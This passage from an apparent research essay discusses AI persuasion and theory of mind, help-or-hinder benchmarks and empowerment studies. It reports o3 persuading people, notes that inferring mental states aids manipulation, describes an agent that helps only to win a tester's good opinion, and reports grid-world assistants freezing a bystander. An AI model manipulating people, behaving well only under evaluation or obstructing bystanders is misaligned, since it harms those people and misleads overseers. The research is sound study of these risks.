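When o3 had to find out what the program knew and valued, it did no better than a persuader that revealed facts at random. Yet it persuaded about half the people who played a role, while asking them on average fewer than one question per game about what they knew or wanted. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade without working out its target's mental states. It can volunteer a lot of information, use familiar arguments, or rely on people to say what they care about.

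The results also suggest that a persuasive model becomes more persuasive when it knows its target's mental states. Showing o3 what the target knew and valued greatly raised its success with the program, and raised it from 43% to 94% with people who had their own values. The increase with people who had assigned values wasn't statistically significant. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, and the increase from 43% was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. The evidence for the large increase with the program is much stronger because it comes from about 200 games in each condition.

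A newer model might work out unaided what o3 had to be shown. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether models could act strategically on what others know. Models released before mid-2025 failed all the tasks, while more recent ones matched people at modelling others. Since o3 is one of the older models, its 6% result is a poor guide to current ones.

None of these experiments improved a model's ability to infer mental states without also changing its other abilities, so they don't measure how much that improvement would add to its ability to manipulate people. They do suggest that a model with a low theory of mind score may still be able to influence people, and that the ability to infer what someone knows and wants is useful for manipulating them, though it would be just as useful for teaching them well.

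### What a high score leaves open

A help-or-hinder score measures a capability, while the weight in the formal models represents a disposition, meaning what an agent tends to do with its capabilities. The score is poor evidence of the disposition. If a machine that would help people and a machine that would obstruct them would each score 95%, that score is no evidence of which kind of machine was tested.

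To learn about a machine's disposition, testers have to see what it does when it could either help or hinder. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) comes closer to this than a help-or-hinder test does, because it scores the assistant's own conduct rather than its judgment of someone else's. In some of its tests, a simulated student asks for guidance on a question without being told the answer, and the assistant scores well if it offers useful support without giving the answer away. Conduct can mislead too, because an agent with Blue's two weights would help whenever it valued the tester's good opinion more than the obstruction.

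Defenders of help-or-hinder tests reply, with good reason, that a machine needs to recognise hindrance to avoid causing it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) show how an assistant can obstruct people without any negative weight. They trained assistants to help one user in a small grid world that also contained a bystander, then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random. The bystander had less in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

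Yang and colleagues' definition counts any loss, however small, so rates near 50% could mean that the assistants helped bystanders about as often as they harmed them. The highest rate is harder to explain this way. It came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps and were good at inferring the user's goal, but took no account of their effect on the bystander. Assistants that had the same powers but maximised the user's empowerment had the lowest rate, 27%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it.

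A machine must also be able to recognise hindrance to notice when someone else causes it. A household robot that can't tell a burglar from a guest may help the burglar get in. *AVCORP* (2026) uses theory of mind to identify and resist deception. So there is a good case for building machines that recognise hindrance and for testing whether they do.

But recognizing that an action hinders someone prevents harm only if the machine gives that person some weight. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues changed the assistant's objective to the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals with the new assistant. The sum gives the two people equal weight, but Yang and colleagues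 acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom an assistant should put first.
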